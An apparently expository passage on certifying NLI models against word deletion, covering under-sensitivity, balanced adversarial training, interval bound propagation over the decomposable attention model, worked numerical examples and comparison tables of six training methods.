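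Jacobsen and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position indicated the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. The digits were intact, so the network had become too sensitive to the pixel and not sensitive enough to the digit. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for learning a second clue once one is sufficient. A modified objective reduced their reversible network's error on this test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

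Defences against over-sensitivity can make under-sensitivity worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) report in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small pixel changes are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network certified to be at least 87% accurate on handwritten digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images automatically within that limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of them, but its label matched the human judges' label for 63%. For 50 images altered by hand, the labels matched for 12%, because most of these now looked like a different digit to people. The certificate's proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the correct label had changed.

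When changes to a few pixels had turned one digit into another, an undefended network agreed with the judges 80% of the time. Three networks with defences against that kind of change agreed with them 38–58% of the time.

### Balancing the two in text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text by attacking classifiers in two ways. A synonym attack replaces words with similar ones and succeeds if the prediction changes, which indicates over-sensitivity. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same, which indicates under-sensitivity. In one MNLI hypothesis, replacing "Employers" with "employee" raised BERT's confidence in entailment from 99.3% to 99.5%.

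They compared four ways of training BERT on MNLI:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Synonym attack succeeds (%) | Antonym attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, against synonym attacks | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonym replacement | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Random synonym replacement, a form of training for certified robustness, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made antonym attacks more successful. The same happened with RoBERTa, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Ordinary adversarial training protected less against synonym attacks but did not make BERT more vulnerable to antonym attacks, so some protection against synonym attacks is possible without this trade-off.

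Balanced training uses both kinds of altered text. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\max\left(0,\; d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) - d(x, x_{\text{ant}}) + m\right)$$

*d* is the distance between the network's internal representations of two texts. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least a margin *m*. Training with this penalty reduced both kinds of failure compared with ordinary training, without lowering accuracy, but it protected less well against synonyms than the specialised methods did.

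The attack rates are approximate, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the correct label. The trade-off depends on the edit. Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off on MNLI when they added or removed negations, but they did find one on a dataset of paired questions. Of these edits, only removing a negation resembles a deletion.

Extending balanced training to deletions would require examples of both harmless and harmful deletions. Dictionaries list antonyms, but there can be no such list of words that are safe to delete, because a word can be redundant in one sentence and decisive in another. "Blue" matters in the premise about the boy only because the hypothesis mentions the colour of his clothes.

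## Bounding the output over every possible deletion

To prove that deleting words from a text never raises the model's confidence in its original prediction, Welbl and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on every number the network computes, and these bounds hold whichever words are deleted. The proof succeeds if the upper bound on that confidence is no higher than the confidence on the full text.

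The technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), is based on interval arithmetic, which *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) traces to work by the mathematician Ramon Moore in 1966. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used IBP to train image classifiers that provably resist small pixel changes. A year later, two groups applied it to text. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) covered typing errors and synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) covered texts in which any number of words may be replaced with similar ones, and listed deletions among the changes to handle in future work.

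### Limits through a single layer

A linear layer multiplies each incoming number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Take a layer with one output:

$$y = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$$

Suppose *y* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1, where *x*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *x*₂ between 1 and 3. The weight on *x*₁ is positive and the weight on *x*₂ is negative, so *y* is largest when *x*₁ is at its upper limit and *x*₂ is at its lower limit. This gives an upper limit of 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. *y* is smallest when *x*₁ is at its lower limit and *x*₂ is at its upper limit, which gives 0 − 9 + 1 = −8.

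Gowal and colleagues calculate both limits together from the midpoint *μ* and the radius *r* (half the width) of each interval:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

*W* contains the weights, |*W*| contains their absolute values, and *b* contains the constants. In the example, the midpoints are 1 and 2 and both radii are 1. The new midpoint is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3 and the new radius is 2 + 3 = 5, so the range is again −8 to 2.

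An activation function then transforms each output separately. The usual ones are monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, so one only has to transform the two limits. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the interval from −8 to 2 into one from 0 to 2. The network of Welbl and colleagues uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$$

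Softplus turns the same interval into one from 0.0003 to 2.127. Its output is always above zero, and the deletion bounds depend on this.

At the end of the network, the limits on the class scores have to become a limit on a probability. The softmax gives class *c* its highest possible probability when the score of *c* is at its upper limit *u* and every other score is at its lower limit *ℓ*:

$$P_{\max}(c) = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

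If the predicted class scores between 1 and 2 and neither of the other two classes can score below 0, the ceiling is 78.7%.

All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

### Relations that intervals lose

Each of these steps gives the tightest possible bounds for one layer, but not necessarily for a chain of layers, because the intervals don't record which values occur together.

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next computes *h*₁ − *h*₂. The result is 2*x*₂, so it lies between −2 and 2. IBP bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, each between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for their difference. The difference can't reach 4, because *h*₁ is 2 only if *x*₁ is 1, and *h*₂ is −2 only if *x*₁ is −1.

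Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for a chain of linear layers. With two layers and an input radius of *ε*, the exact radius and the IBP radius are:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

In the exact version, positive and negative terms can cancel before the minus signs disappear. IBP removes the signs first, so nothing cancels.

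A loose bound can make a proof fail even when the property is true. In a small ReLU network that Mao and colleagues use as an illustration, the property is that one score stays below another for every allowed input. The first score minus the second never rises above −0.3, so the property holds, but IBP can only show that this difference is at most 0.6, which is not enough to prove it.

The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) contain every value that can occur, though they may also include some that can't. A successful proof is therefore valid however loose the bounds are.

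### The decomposable attention model

Welbl and colleagues verify the network from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). Its design assumes that matching up words is often enough to solve NLI. For example, suppose a premise says that Bob "cannot sleep" in his room because of the "thunder and lightning" outside. Matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to show that Bob is awake, and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" shows that "It is sunny outside" is false. The model has about 382,000 parameters and labelled 86.3% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, the same share as a network with 3.4 million parameters.

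Let *a*₁, …, *a_I* be the word vectors of the hypothesis and *b*₁, …, *b_J* those of the premise. The model contains three small networks, *F*, *G* and *H*. It begins by scoring how well each hypothesis word matches each premise word:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i) \cdot F(b_j)$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.

The model then turns the scores into attention weights, using the softmax in two directions:

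$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{kj}}}$$

For a given hypothesis word *i*, the weights *p* add up to 1 over the premise words. For a given premise word *j*, the weights *q* add up to 1 over the hypothesis words. Each word then gets a weighted average of the words in the other sentence:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, b_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \sum_i q_{ij}\, a_i$$

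If the hypothesis word is "awake", its average *β* should consist mostly of "cannot" and "sleep". The network *G* compares each word with its average, and the model adds up the results for each sentence:

$$v_1 = \sum_i G([a_i; \beta_i]), \qquad v_2 = \sum_j g_j \quad \text{with} \quad g_j = G([\alpha_j; b_j])$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. Finally, *H* turns the two sums into one score per class:

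$$\text{scores} = H([v_1; v_2])$$

None of these equations uses the order of the words, so the model wrongly predicts that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play". This is convenient for verification, because a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours and stays the same when they are deleted. Parikh and colleagues also tested a slightly more accurate version, at 86.8%, that mixes each word with the rest of its own sentence, so deleting one word would change the representation of all the others.

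### Deleting one word

Suppose someone deletes the premise word at a known position *r*. The scores of the remaining words don't change, and neither do their weights *q*, because those add up over the hypothesis. So every remaining *g_j* keeps its value, and *v*₂ simply loses one summand:

$$v_2' = v_2 - g_r$$

The weights *p* do change, since they have to add up to 1 over the words that are left. Welbl and colleagues rescale them by the ratio of the old total to the new one, which amounts to dividing by the share of attention that remains:

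$$p_{ij}' = p_{ij} \cdot \frac{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}}{\sum_{k \ne r} e^{e_{ik}}} = \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ir}}$$

Suppose a hypothesis word gives the three premise words weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the middle word is deleted, the other two weights are divided by their sum, 0.5, and become 0.4 and 0.6. The new weights give a new *β* for each hypothesis word, and so a new *v*₁. Every step so far is exact, and running the rest of the network would give the exact probability.

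Intervals come in when the position is unknown. Welbl and colleagues compute *β_i* once for each word that might be missing. For each number in the vector, they then take the smallest and the largest value that occurred:

$$\min_r \beta_i^{(r)} \;\le\; \beta_i' \;\le\; \max_r \beta_i^{(r)}$$

These limits are elementwise, meaning each number in the vector has its own lower and upper limit. Suppose one deletion gives (1, 5) and another gives (3, 2). The first number then lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 5. The limits describe a box that also contains (3, 5), which neither deletion produces.

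For *v*₂, one subtracts the largest or the smallest summand. IBP then carries the limits through *G* and *H* to the class scores.

### Deleting any set of words

This approach stops working when any number of words may be deleted, because a 14-word premise has 16,382 reduced inputs and each would need its own *β*. Welbl and colleagues avoid this by using two facts about averages and sums.

The weighted vector *β_i* is an average of word vectors, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. Let *D* be the set of deleted words and *b*<sub>max</sub> the elementwise maximum of all the premise's word vectors. Then

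$$\beta_i' = \sum_{j \notin D} p_{ij}'\, b_j \;\le\; b_{\max} \sum_{j \notin D} p_{ij}' = b_{\max}$$

The last step holds because the rescaled weights add up to 1 for every *D*. By the same argument, *β_i′* can't fall below the elementwise minimum *b*<sub>min</sub>.

These limits do not depend on the attention weights. A word that received 1% of the attention counts as much as one that received 90%, because it might be the only word left. The limits are also the same for every hypothesis word, so one pass over the premise is enough to find them.

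The bound on *v*₂ depends on softplus. Since *G* ends with softplus, every number in every *g_j* is positive, and deleting a word can only make the sum smaller. At least one word remains, so the sum is at least as large as the smallest summand. At least one word is missing, so the sum has lost at least the smallest summand:

$$\min_j g_j \;\le\; v_2' \;\le\; v_2 - \min_j g_j$$

The upper limit is the same as for a single deletion, because further deletions only lower the sum.

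The bound would be false if the summands could be negative. For example, the summands −1, −2 and 3 add up to 0, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0 − (−2) = 2, but deleting the two negative ones raises the sum to 3. Parikh and colleagues used ReLU, which never gives a negative output, so the argument would work for their version too.

The remaining steps use ordinary IBP to pass the limits on *β_i* through *G* and sum the results over the hypothesis words, which gives limits on *v*₁. These and the limits on *v*₂ then go through *H*, and the softmax formula converts the resulting limits on the scores into an upper limit on the probability. The same derivation covers deletions from the hypothesis by symmetry.

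### A worked example

A much smaller model shows the whole calculation. It has one hypothesis word and three premise words, and each word vector is a single number. It also leaves out *G* on the hypothesis side, so *v*₁ is just the weighted average *β*.

| Premise word | Vector *b* | Attention weight *p* | Summand *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

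For the full premise, *β* is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.05 and *v*₂ is 2.2. There are two classes. The predicted class has the score

$$s = v_2 - 1 + w\beta$$

and the other class always scores 0, so the confidence is *eˢ* / (*eˢ* + 1). The number *w* determines how much the weighted average matters.

Any words may be deleted as long as at least one remains. The weighted average then lies between the smallest and largest word vectors, −1 and 2. The sum *v*₂ lies between 0.4 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.

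Let *w* be 0.1. On the full premise the score is 1.205 and the confidence is 0.769. The limits allow a score of at most 1.8 − 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0, so the confidence on any reduced input is at most 0.731. This is below 0.769, so the property holds for all six reduced inputs.

If *w* is 0.3 instead, the original confidence is almost the same, at 0.771, but the highest score rises to 1.8 − 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 and the ceiling to 0.802. The proof fails, so the verifier must return "unknown".

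With only six reduced inputs, one can check what really happens:

| Words kept | *β* | *v*₂ | Score, *w* = 0.3 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (full premise) | 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.215 | 0.771 |
| 2, 3 | −0.438 | 1.8 | 0.669 | 0.661 |
| 1, 2 | −0.143 | 1.5 | 0.457 | 0.612 |
| 1, 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.430 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.150 | 0.463 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.200 | 0.450 |

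No deletion brings the confidence above 0.661, so the property holds by a wide margin. The ceiling of 0.802 is higher because it combines *β* = 2, which occurs only when word 1 is the only word left, with *v*₂ = 1.8, which occurs only when word 1 is the one missing.

Each of the four limits is exact by itself, because some deletion reaches it. The whole error comes from combining them.

For positive *w*, the proof succeeds up to about 0.205, but the property holds up to about 0.923. The result is "unknown" between these values because the bounds are too loose, and above the second because the property is false. With *w* = 1, for example, keeping only word 1 raises the confidence from 0.777 to 0.802.

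Splitting the problem by the number of missing words can make a failed proof succeed. With *w* = 0.3 and exactly one missing word, *β* is at most 1.1 and *v*₂ at most 1.8, so the upper bound is 0.756. With two missing words, *β* can reach 2 but *v*₂ is at most 1.1, so the upper bound is 0.668. Both bounds are below 0.771, so together they prove the property. This requires a second calculation, and a longer premise would have more cases.

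### Where the full model loses precision

In the full model, the box contains many more combinations of values that can't occur together. Each word vector has 200 numbers, and the largest value of each number may come from a different word. A box in 200 dimensions has 2²⁰⁰ corners, but a 14-word premise has only 16,382 reduced inputs, so almost none of the corners correspond to any text.

Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty with typos. A box around every version of a sentence with up to three typos would also contain versions in which every character is wrong. They started instead from a tighter shape, whose corners come from the sentences with a single typo, and used boxes only from the first layer onwards.

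The sum *v*₂ can cause even larger errors. If a premise has 14 words whose summands are all (0.7, 0.7), and the score is the first number of *v*₂ minus the second, then the score is 0 whichever words are missing. Each number ranges from 0.7, with one word left, to 9.1, with one word missing. Because IBP bounds the two numbers separately, it allows a score as high as 9.1 − 0.7 = 8.4. In a two-class model where the other score is 0, the true confidence is always 50%, but IBP's upper bound is 99.98%.

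The bounds also lose precision because they treat each hypothesis word separately. A deletion affects all the words' weighted vectors at once, but the bounds allow each vector its worst value, even if those values would require different deletions.

The final step also limits each class score separately. Suppose the last layer gives one class the score *h* and the other *h* − 1, with *h* between 0 and 2. The scores always differ by 1, so the first class always has a probability of 73.1%. Separate limits allow scores of 2 and −1, which can't occur together and would give the first class a probability of 95.3%. Gowal and colleagues avoid this in their image classifiers by subtracting one score's formula from the other before inserting any limits. This brought a small but consistent improvement in their tests.

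By contrast, Welbl and colleagues avoid seriously loosening the bounds at the attention step by using the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Jia and colleagues verified the same model against word replacements, which change the word vectors and hence the scores. They gave each attention weight its own interval and multiplied it by the interval for the word's vector. With deletions, this method would let every weight range from 0, if the word is missing, to 1, if it is the only one left. In the worked example, that would put the weighted average between −1 and 2.5, but reaching 2.5 would require words 1 and 3 to each receive 100% of the attention. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 lowers the upper limit to 2.

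Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, extend this idea to uncertain scores. They prove that an attention-weighted sum is smallest when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its interval. For *K* words that leaves 2ᴷ combinations, but sorting the words by value reduces the number to check to *K* + 1. In one test on images of two handwritten digits, a verifier using this calculation proved 77.8% of the correctly classified images robust, compared with 20.3% for CROWN, a widely used method. The bound is the tightest possible for given score intervals, but it ignores any link between one score and another, or between the scores and the values they weight.

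Errors can also grow from layer to layer, which is known as the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar give an extreme example, in which a pair of numbers rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by about 15% at every step, then receives an input of at most *ε*. The true values never move further than 4.7*ε* from zero. But IBP can only use upright boxes, so it puts a larger upright box around each rotated one, and after 20 steps its limits are 93*ε* from zero. The decomposable attention model has only four layers after the weighted vectors, two in *G* and two in *H*, so this effect is smaller than it would be in a deeper network.

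*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes one tighter method, which solves an optimisation problem for the minimum and maximum of each value. It can take the relations between values into account, but it needs far more computation than a few multiplications. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best methods for training verifiable networks still rely on IBP, despite its loose bounds.

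### The cost of a proof

Welbl and colleagues timed the methods on 300 SNLI inputs, processing the inputs one at a time on one graphics processor. In the table, *L* is the number of words and *b* is the number of candidates the beam search keeps.

| Method | Time for 300 inputs (seconds) | Most runs of the network per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 2 | 1 |
| IBP | 3 | 2 |
| Beam search | 505 | *b* × *L* |
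| Exhaustive search, capped | 45,674 | 200,000 |

IBP took only a second longer than ordinary prediction. Beam search took about 170 times as long as IBP. The capped exhaustive search took about 15,000 times as long as IBP, or two and a half minutes per input, even though it stopped at the first violation it found.

A 17-word premise has 131,072 versions, so the cap of 200,000 runs is enough to test them all, but it is not enough for an 18-word premise. IBP has no such limit on length, although if the proof fails, one still has to search for a violation.

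Jia and colleagues measured a similar gap in running time for word replacements. IBP took 5 seconds for 1,000 film reviews on one of their networks, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines promising versions of a text, took over three hours.

IBP's advantage over exhaustive search grows with text length, because each added word doubles the number of versions to check, while IBP still needs only the equivalent of two runs of the model.

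## Training for the property and counting what can be proved

Tighter bounds can't prove a property that is false, and this one is usually false for an ordinarily trained network. Welbl and colleagues therefore trained the decomposable attention model in six ways and measured how often each version satisfied the no-increase property when premise words were deleted.

### Penalising violations

Standard training, the baseline, only trains the network to give a high probability to the correct label of a full text. The other five methods add a second term to this objective, weighted by *λ*. Welbl and colleagues tried values of *λ* from 0.01 to 100.

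The simplest method is data augmentation. During training, one deletes a random set of words, compares the network's confidence before and after, and penalises any rise:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\; P(\hat{y} \mid x') - P(\hat{y} \mid x)\right)$$

In the opening example, the rise from 86.4% to 91.9% would cost 0.055*λ*. A deletion that lowers the confidence costs nothing.

A random deletion is rarely the worst one, so adversarial training first searches for a bad one. One version draws 512 random deletions and penalises the one that raises the confidence most. Those 512 are about 3% of the possible reduced inputs for a 14-word premise, and about one in 8,000 for a 22-word premise. The other version uses a beam search with ten candidates. Both repeat the search throughout training, because the worst deletions change as the network changes.

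### Rewarding uncertainty

Entropy regularisation trains a network to be unsure about reduced inputs. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With three classes, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 1.10 when each has a third.

Feng and colleagues introduced this remedy along with input reduction. They reduced every training example, kept all the shortest versions, and trained their existing networks further to maximise

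$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \ln P(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H(\tilde{x})$$

The first sum covers the ordinary examples and the second covers the reduced ones. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed. It rose from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD, stayed at 85.7% on SNLI and fell by less than 0.1 points on VQA.

Afterwards, input reduction could no longer delete as many words. The average length of the remaining text rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", and the network's confidence on the reduced question fell from 91% to 52%.

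Feng and colleagues also repeated their tests on crowd workers:

| Task | Human accuracy on reduced text, before (%) | After (%) | Preferred to random deletion, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 62.8 |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9 | 56.9 |
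| VQA | 40.6 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

People's accuracy would probably have risen anyway, since they had more words to read. The preferences are better evidence because the random deletions left the same number of words. These preferences rose by 7 to 9 points on SQuAD and SNLI but barely changed on VQA. The effect on SNLI was still modest, as people got only 32% of the reduced entailment pairs right, compared with 76% of the full ones.

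When Feng and colleagues trained on random deletions of the same length, neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced texts improved, so the choice of reduced inputs mattered.

### Training against the ceiling

All of these methods train on particular deletions, so a network can learn to handle those and still fail on others. IBP training instead penalises the ceiling that interval bound propagation calculates for all deletions at once:

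$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\; P_{\max}(y) - P(y \mid x)\right)$$

*P*<sub>max</sub>(*y*) is the ceiling on the probability of the correct label *y*. The loss is a hinge loss, which stays at zero up to a limit and then rises steadily. The ceiling is computed from the network's weights by simple arithmetic, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the ceiling.

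In the worked example with *w* = 0.3, the confidence was 0.771 and the ceiling 0.802, so the penalty would be 0.031*λ*, even though no deletion raised the confidence. IBP training therefore penalises loose bounds as well as real violations. Lowering *w* to 0.1 would remove the penalty but also make the model depend less on the weighted average.

Early in training, the bounds are usually too loose for the penalty to help much. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason IBP training can be unstable. For image classifiers, it starts with tighter bounds from a slower method and gradually replaces them with IBP bounds. By the end of training, the two sets of bounds were almost the same because the networks had learned to keep their IBP bounds tight.

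Welbl and colleagues used a simpler remedy, similar to one Gowal and colleagues had found necessary for images. They started each interval at its midpoint and gradually widened it to its full size. They also raised the maximum number of deleted words from 1 to 48.

In the worked example, the weighted average lies between −1 and 2, so training would start with the single point 0.5 and widen it to the interval from −0.25 to 1.25 by the halfway stage. At a tenth of the full width, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.65 and excludes even 0.05, the value for the full premise. This does no harm, because the narrow intervals only guide training and the final proofs use the full-width ones.

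Gowal and colleagues showed how well a network can adapt to IBP. After they trained one with IBP on handwritten digits, IBP alone could guarantee an error rate of at most 8.21% under pixel changes of up to 0.3. A far slower solver, which aims for exact answers, lowered this bound only to 8.05%.

### Three measures, six networks

Welbl and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the network labels correctly.
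- Verified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which IBP proves the no-increase property.
- Beam-search survival is the share that it labels correctly and for which a beam search with ten candidates finds no violation.

The share of pairs that the model labels correctly and that satisfy the property must lie between the IBP and beam search figures, because IBP may fail to prove the property where it holds and beam search may miss a violation.

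| Training | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI verified (%) | SNLI survives search (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI verified (%) | MNLI survives search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Data augmentation | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89 | 1.79 | 4.16 | 61.89 | 2.60 | 5.04 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
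| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
| IBP | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

IBP training multiplied verified accuracy on SNLI by six and a half and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On MNLI, it more than doubled verified accuracy but lowered accuracy by 15 points.

Entropy regularisation slightly improved verified accuracy on both datasets without lowering ordinary accuracy. Data augmentation and both kinds of adversarial training worsened results on MNLI by both measures. Welbl and colleagues point out that MNLI premises are longer and have far more reduced inputs, so random deletions cover a smaller share of them.

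Longer premises also offer more chances for a violation, yet the standard network satisfied the property more often on MNLI than on SNLI. It may have relied less on the premise in MNLI, but the three measures can't test this explanation.

### Mostly real violations

Subtracting the measures from one another shows what happened to every pair in the SNLI test set:

| Outcome | Standard (%) | Adversarial, beam search (%) | IBP (%) |
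|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 22.78 | 23.91 | 24.49 |
| Right label, violation found | 73.86 | 52.33 | 56.25 |
| Right label, undecided | 0.53 | 18.28 | 0.90 |
| Right label, property proved | 2.83 | 5.48 | 18.36 |

After IBP training, only 0.9% of the pairs were undecided, so perfect bounds could add at most 0.9 points to verified accuracy. For about three quarters of the pairs the network labelled correctly, beam search found a deletion that made the network more confident. These are real violations, although some may be very small.

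The standard network's verified accuracy was low because the property was nearly always false. Only 0.53% of its pairs were undecided, so the bounds were not the main problem here either.

For the network trained with beam search, however, IBP could not prove the property and the search could not refute it for 18.28% of the pairs. Either the bounds were too loose for this network, or the network had learned to withstand the deletions this search tries while other deletions still raised its confidence.

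### True but hard to prove

Welbl and colleagues answered this for short texts by exhaustively searching SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens on all six networks. The table includes only pairs that the network labelled correctly. The last column is the share that IBP proved to satisfy the property, divided by the share that actually satisfied it.

| Training | IBP proves it (%) | Exhaustive search confirms it (%) | Survives beam search (%) | Share of true cases proved (%) |
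|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.34 | 5.13 | 5.37 | 85 |
| Data augmentation | 6.48 | 8.59 | 8.78 | 75 |
| Adversarial, random | 1.87 | 6.88 | 7.03 | 27 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 5.13 | 31.90 | 32.14 | 16 |
| Entropy regularisation | 8.35 | 8.90 | 9.28 | 94 |
| IBP | 19.29 | 20.68 | 20.94 | 93 |

The network trained with beam search satisfied the property on 31.90% of these inputs, more than any other network, but IBP could prove it for only 5.13% because its bounds were loose. Beam search missed very few violations, so training with it had not just made violations harder for it to find.

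Verified accuracy would therefore rank the networks wrongly here. It makes beam-search training look barely better than standard training, even though beam-search training made the property hold six times as often.

The difference comes from what each method penalises. Adversarial training changes the network's output on real reduced inputs. The IBP bounds also cover combinations of values that no reduced input produces, and adversarial training does nothing to keep the output low for those. IBP training does, because it penalises the upper bound, which any such combination can raise.

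Image research has found the same pattern. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), adversarial training produces networks that are hard to verify, whereas IBP training makes the bounds tighter. Surprisingly, training with more precise bounds than IBP's consistently gives worse results. The best current methods combine adversarial and IBP training. The same combination might work for deletions, since beam-search training was better at making the property true and IBP training was better at making it provable.

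For such short texts, one could try every deletion on the network trained with beam search. This would certify 31.90% of the inputs, compared with 19.29% when IBP is used for both training and proofs.

Exhaustive search is infeasible for longer texts, so the ranking there is less clear. On the whole SNLI test set, the network trained with beam search satisfies the property on between 5.48% and 23.76% of pairs, so it may or may not do better than the IBP-trained network. On MNLI, the IBP-trained network does better, satisfying the property on at least 17.44% of pairs, compared with at most 7.44% for the network trained with beam search.

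### The cost in accuracy

IBP training lowered accuracy on SNLI by less than two points, but this understates the loss because the baseline had already lost accuracy. Welbl and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for every network, including the baseline, by verified accuracy. Their standard network reached 77.22%, while Parikh and colleagues had reported 86.3% for nearly the same design. The IBP-trained network was almost 11 points below that figure.

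The selection rule also makes it hard to tell how much accuracy one has to give up, because it would reject a network with slightly lower verified accuracy even if that network were much more accurate. In their study of IBP-based training, Kaulen and colleagues use multi-objective tuning, which looks for settings that give the best compromises between several goals.

The MNLI result is more worrying because 44.95% accuracy is only about ten points better than always choosing the most common label, and nine points worse than the 53.9% that Gururangan and colleagues reached with a hypothesis-only classifier. Such a classifier can't violate the property, so its verified accuracy would also be more than three times that of the IBP-trained network on both datasets.

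IBP training may therefore work partly by making the network less dependent on the premise, which would shrink the penalty and also lower accuracy. Swapping the premises, as Elazar and colleagues did with other networks, would test this directly.

IBP training against other kinds of change can reduce accuracy much less. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions* (2019) reports that training against typing errors and synonyms barely changed accuracy on ordinary texts and greatly improved verified accuracy. Those changes leave most of the text's content in place. The deletion bounds have to cover every case down to a single remaining word, which is probably one reason they are harder for the network to satisfy.

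All the deletion results come from one small network, with words deleted only from the premise. Welbl and colleagues also found under-sensitivity to deleted hypothesis words, but they did not train against it.

### Later attempts

No one seems to have published a replication of these results or an improvement on them for the same property. Researchers still use IBP to train text models, but against changes other than deletion. In late 2026, Xie and Alanwar trained small recurrent networks against bounds that hold no matter how many times a stretch of altered text is repeated before a document. One type of network stayed above 80% accuracy in every run, while another fell below 78% in two of three.

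Others have trained larger networks to react to missing words, without proving anything. Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies for RoBERTa's confidence on meaningless texts, some of which they had made by deleting half the words:

| Remedy | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI, meaningless texts rejected (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI, meaningless texts rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject low-confidence predictions | 88.0 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 58.0 |
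| The same, after entropy regularisation | 89.7 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| Extra class for invalid text | 90.9 | 98.4 | 85.4 | 97.1 |

The extra class worked best at recognising meaningless texts. With it, RoBERTa kept all of its ordinary accuracy on SNLI and lost about two points on MNLI. But these texts were badly damaged, and rejecting them is easier than noticing one missing word in a sentence that still reads well.

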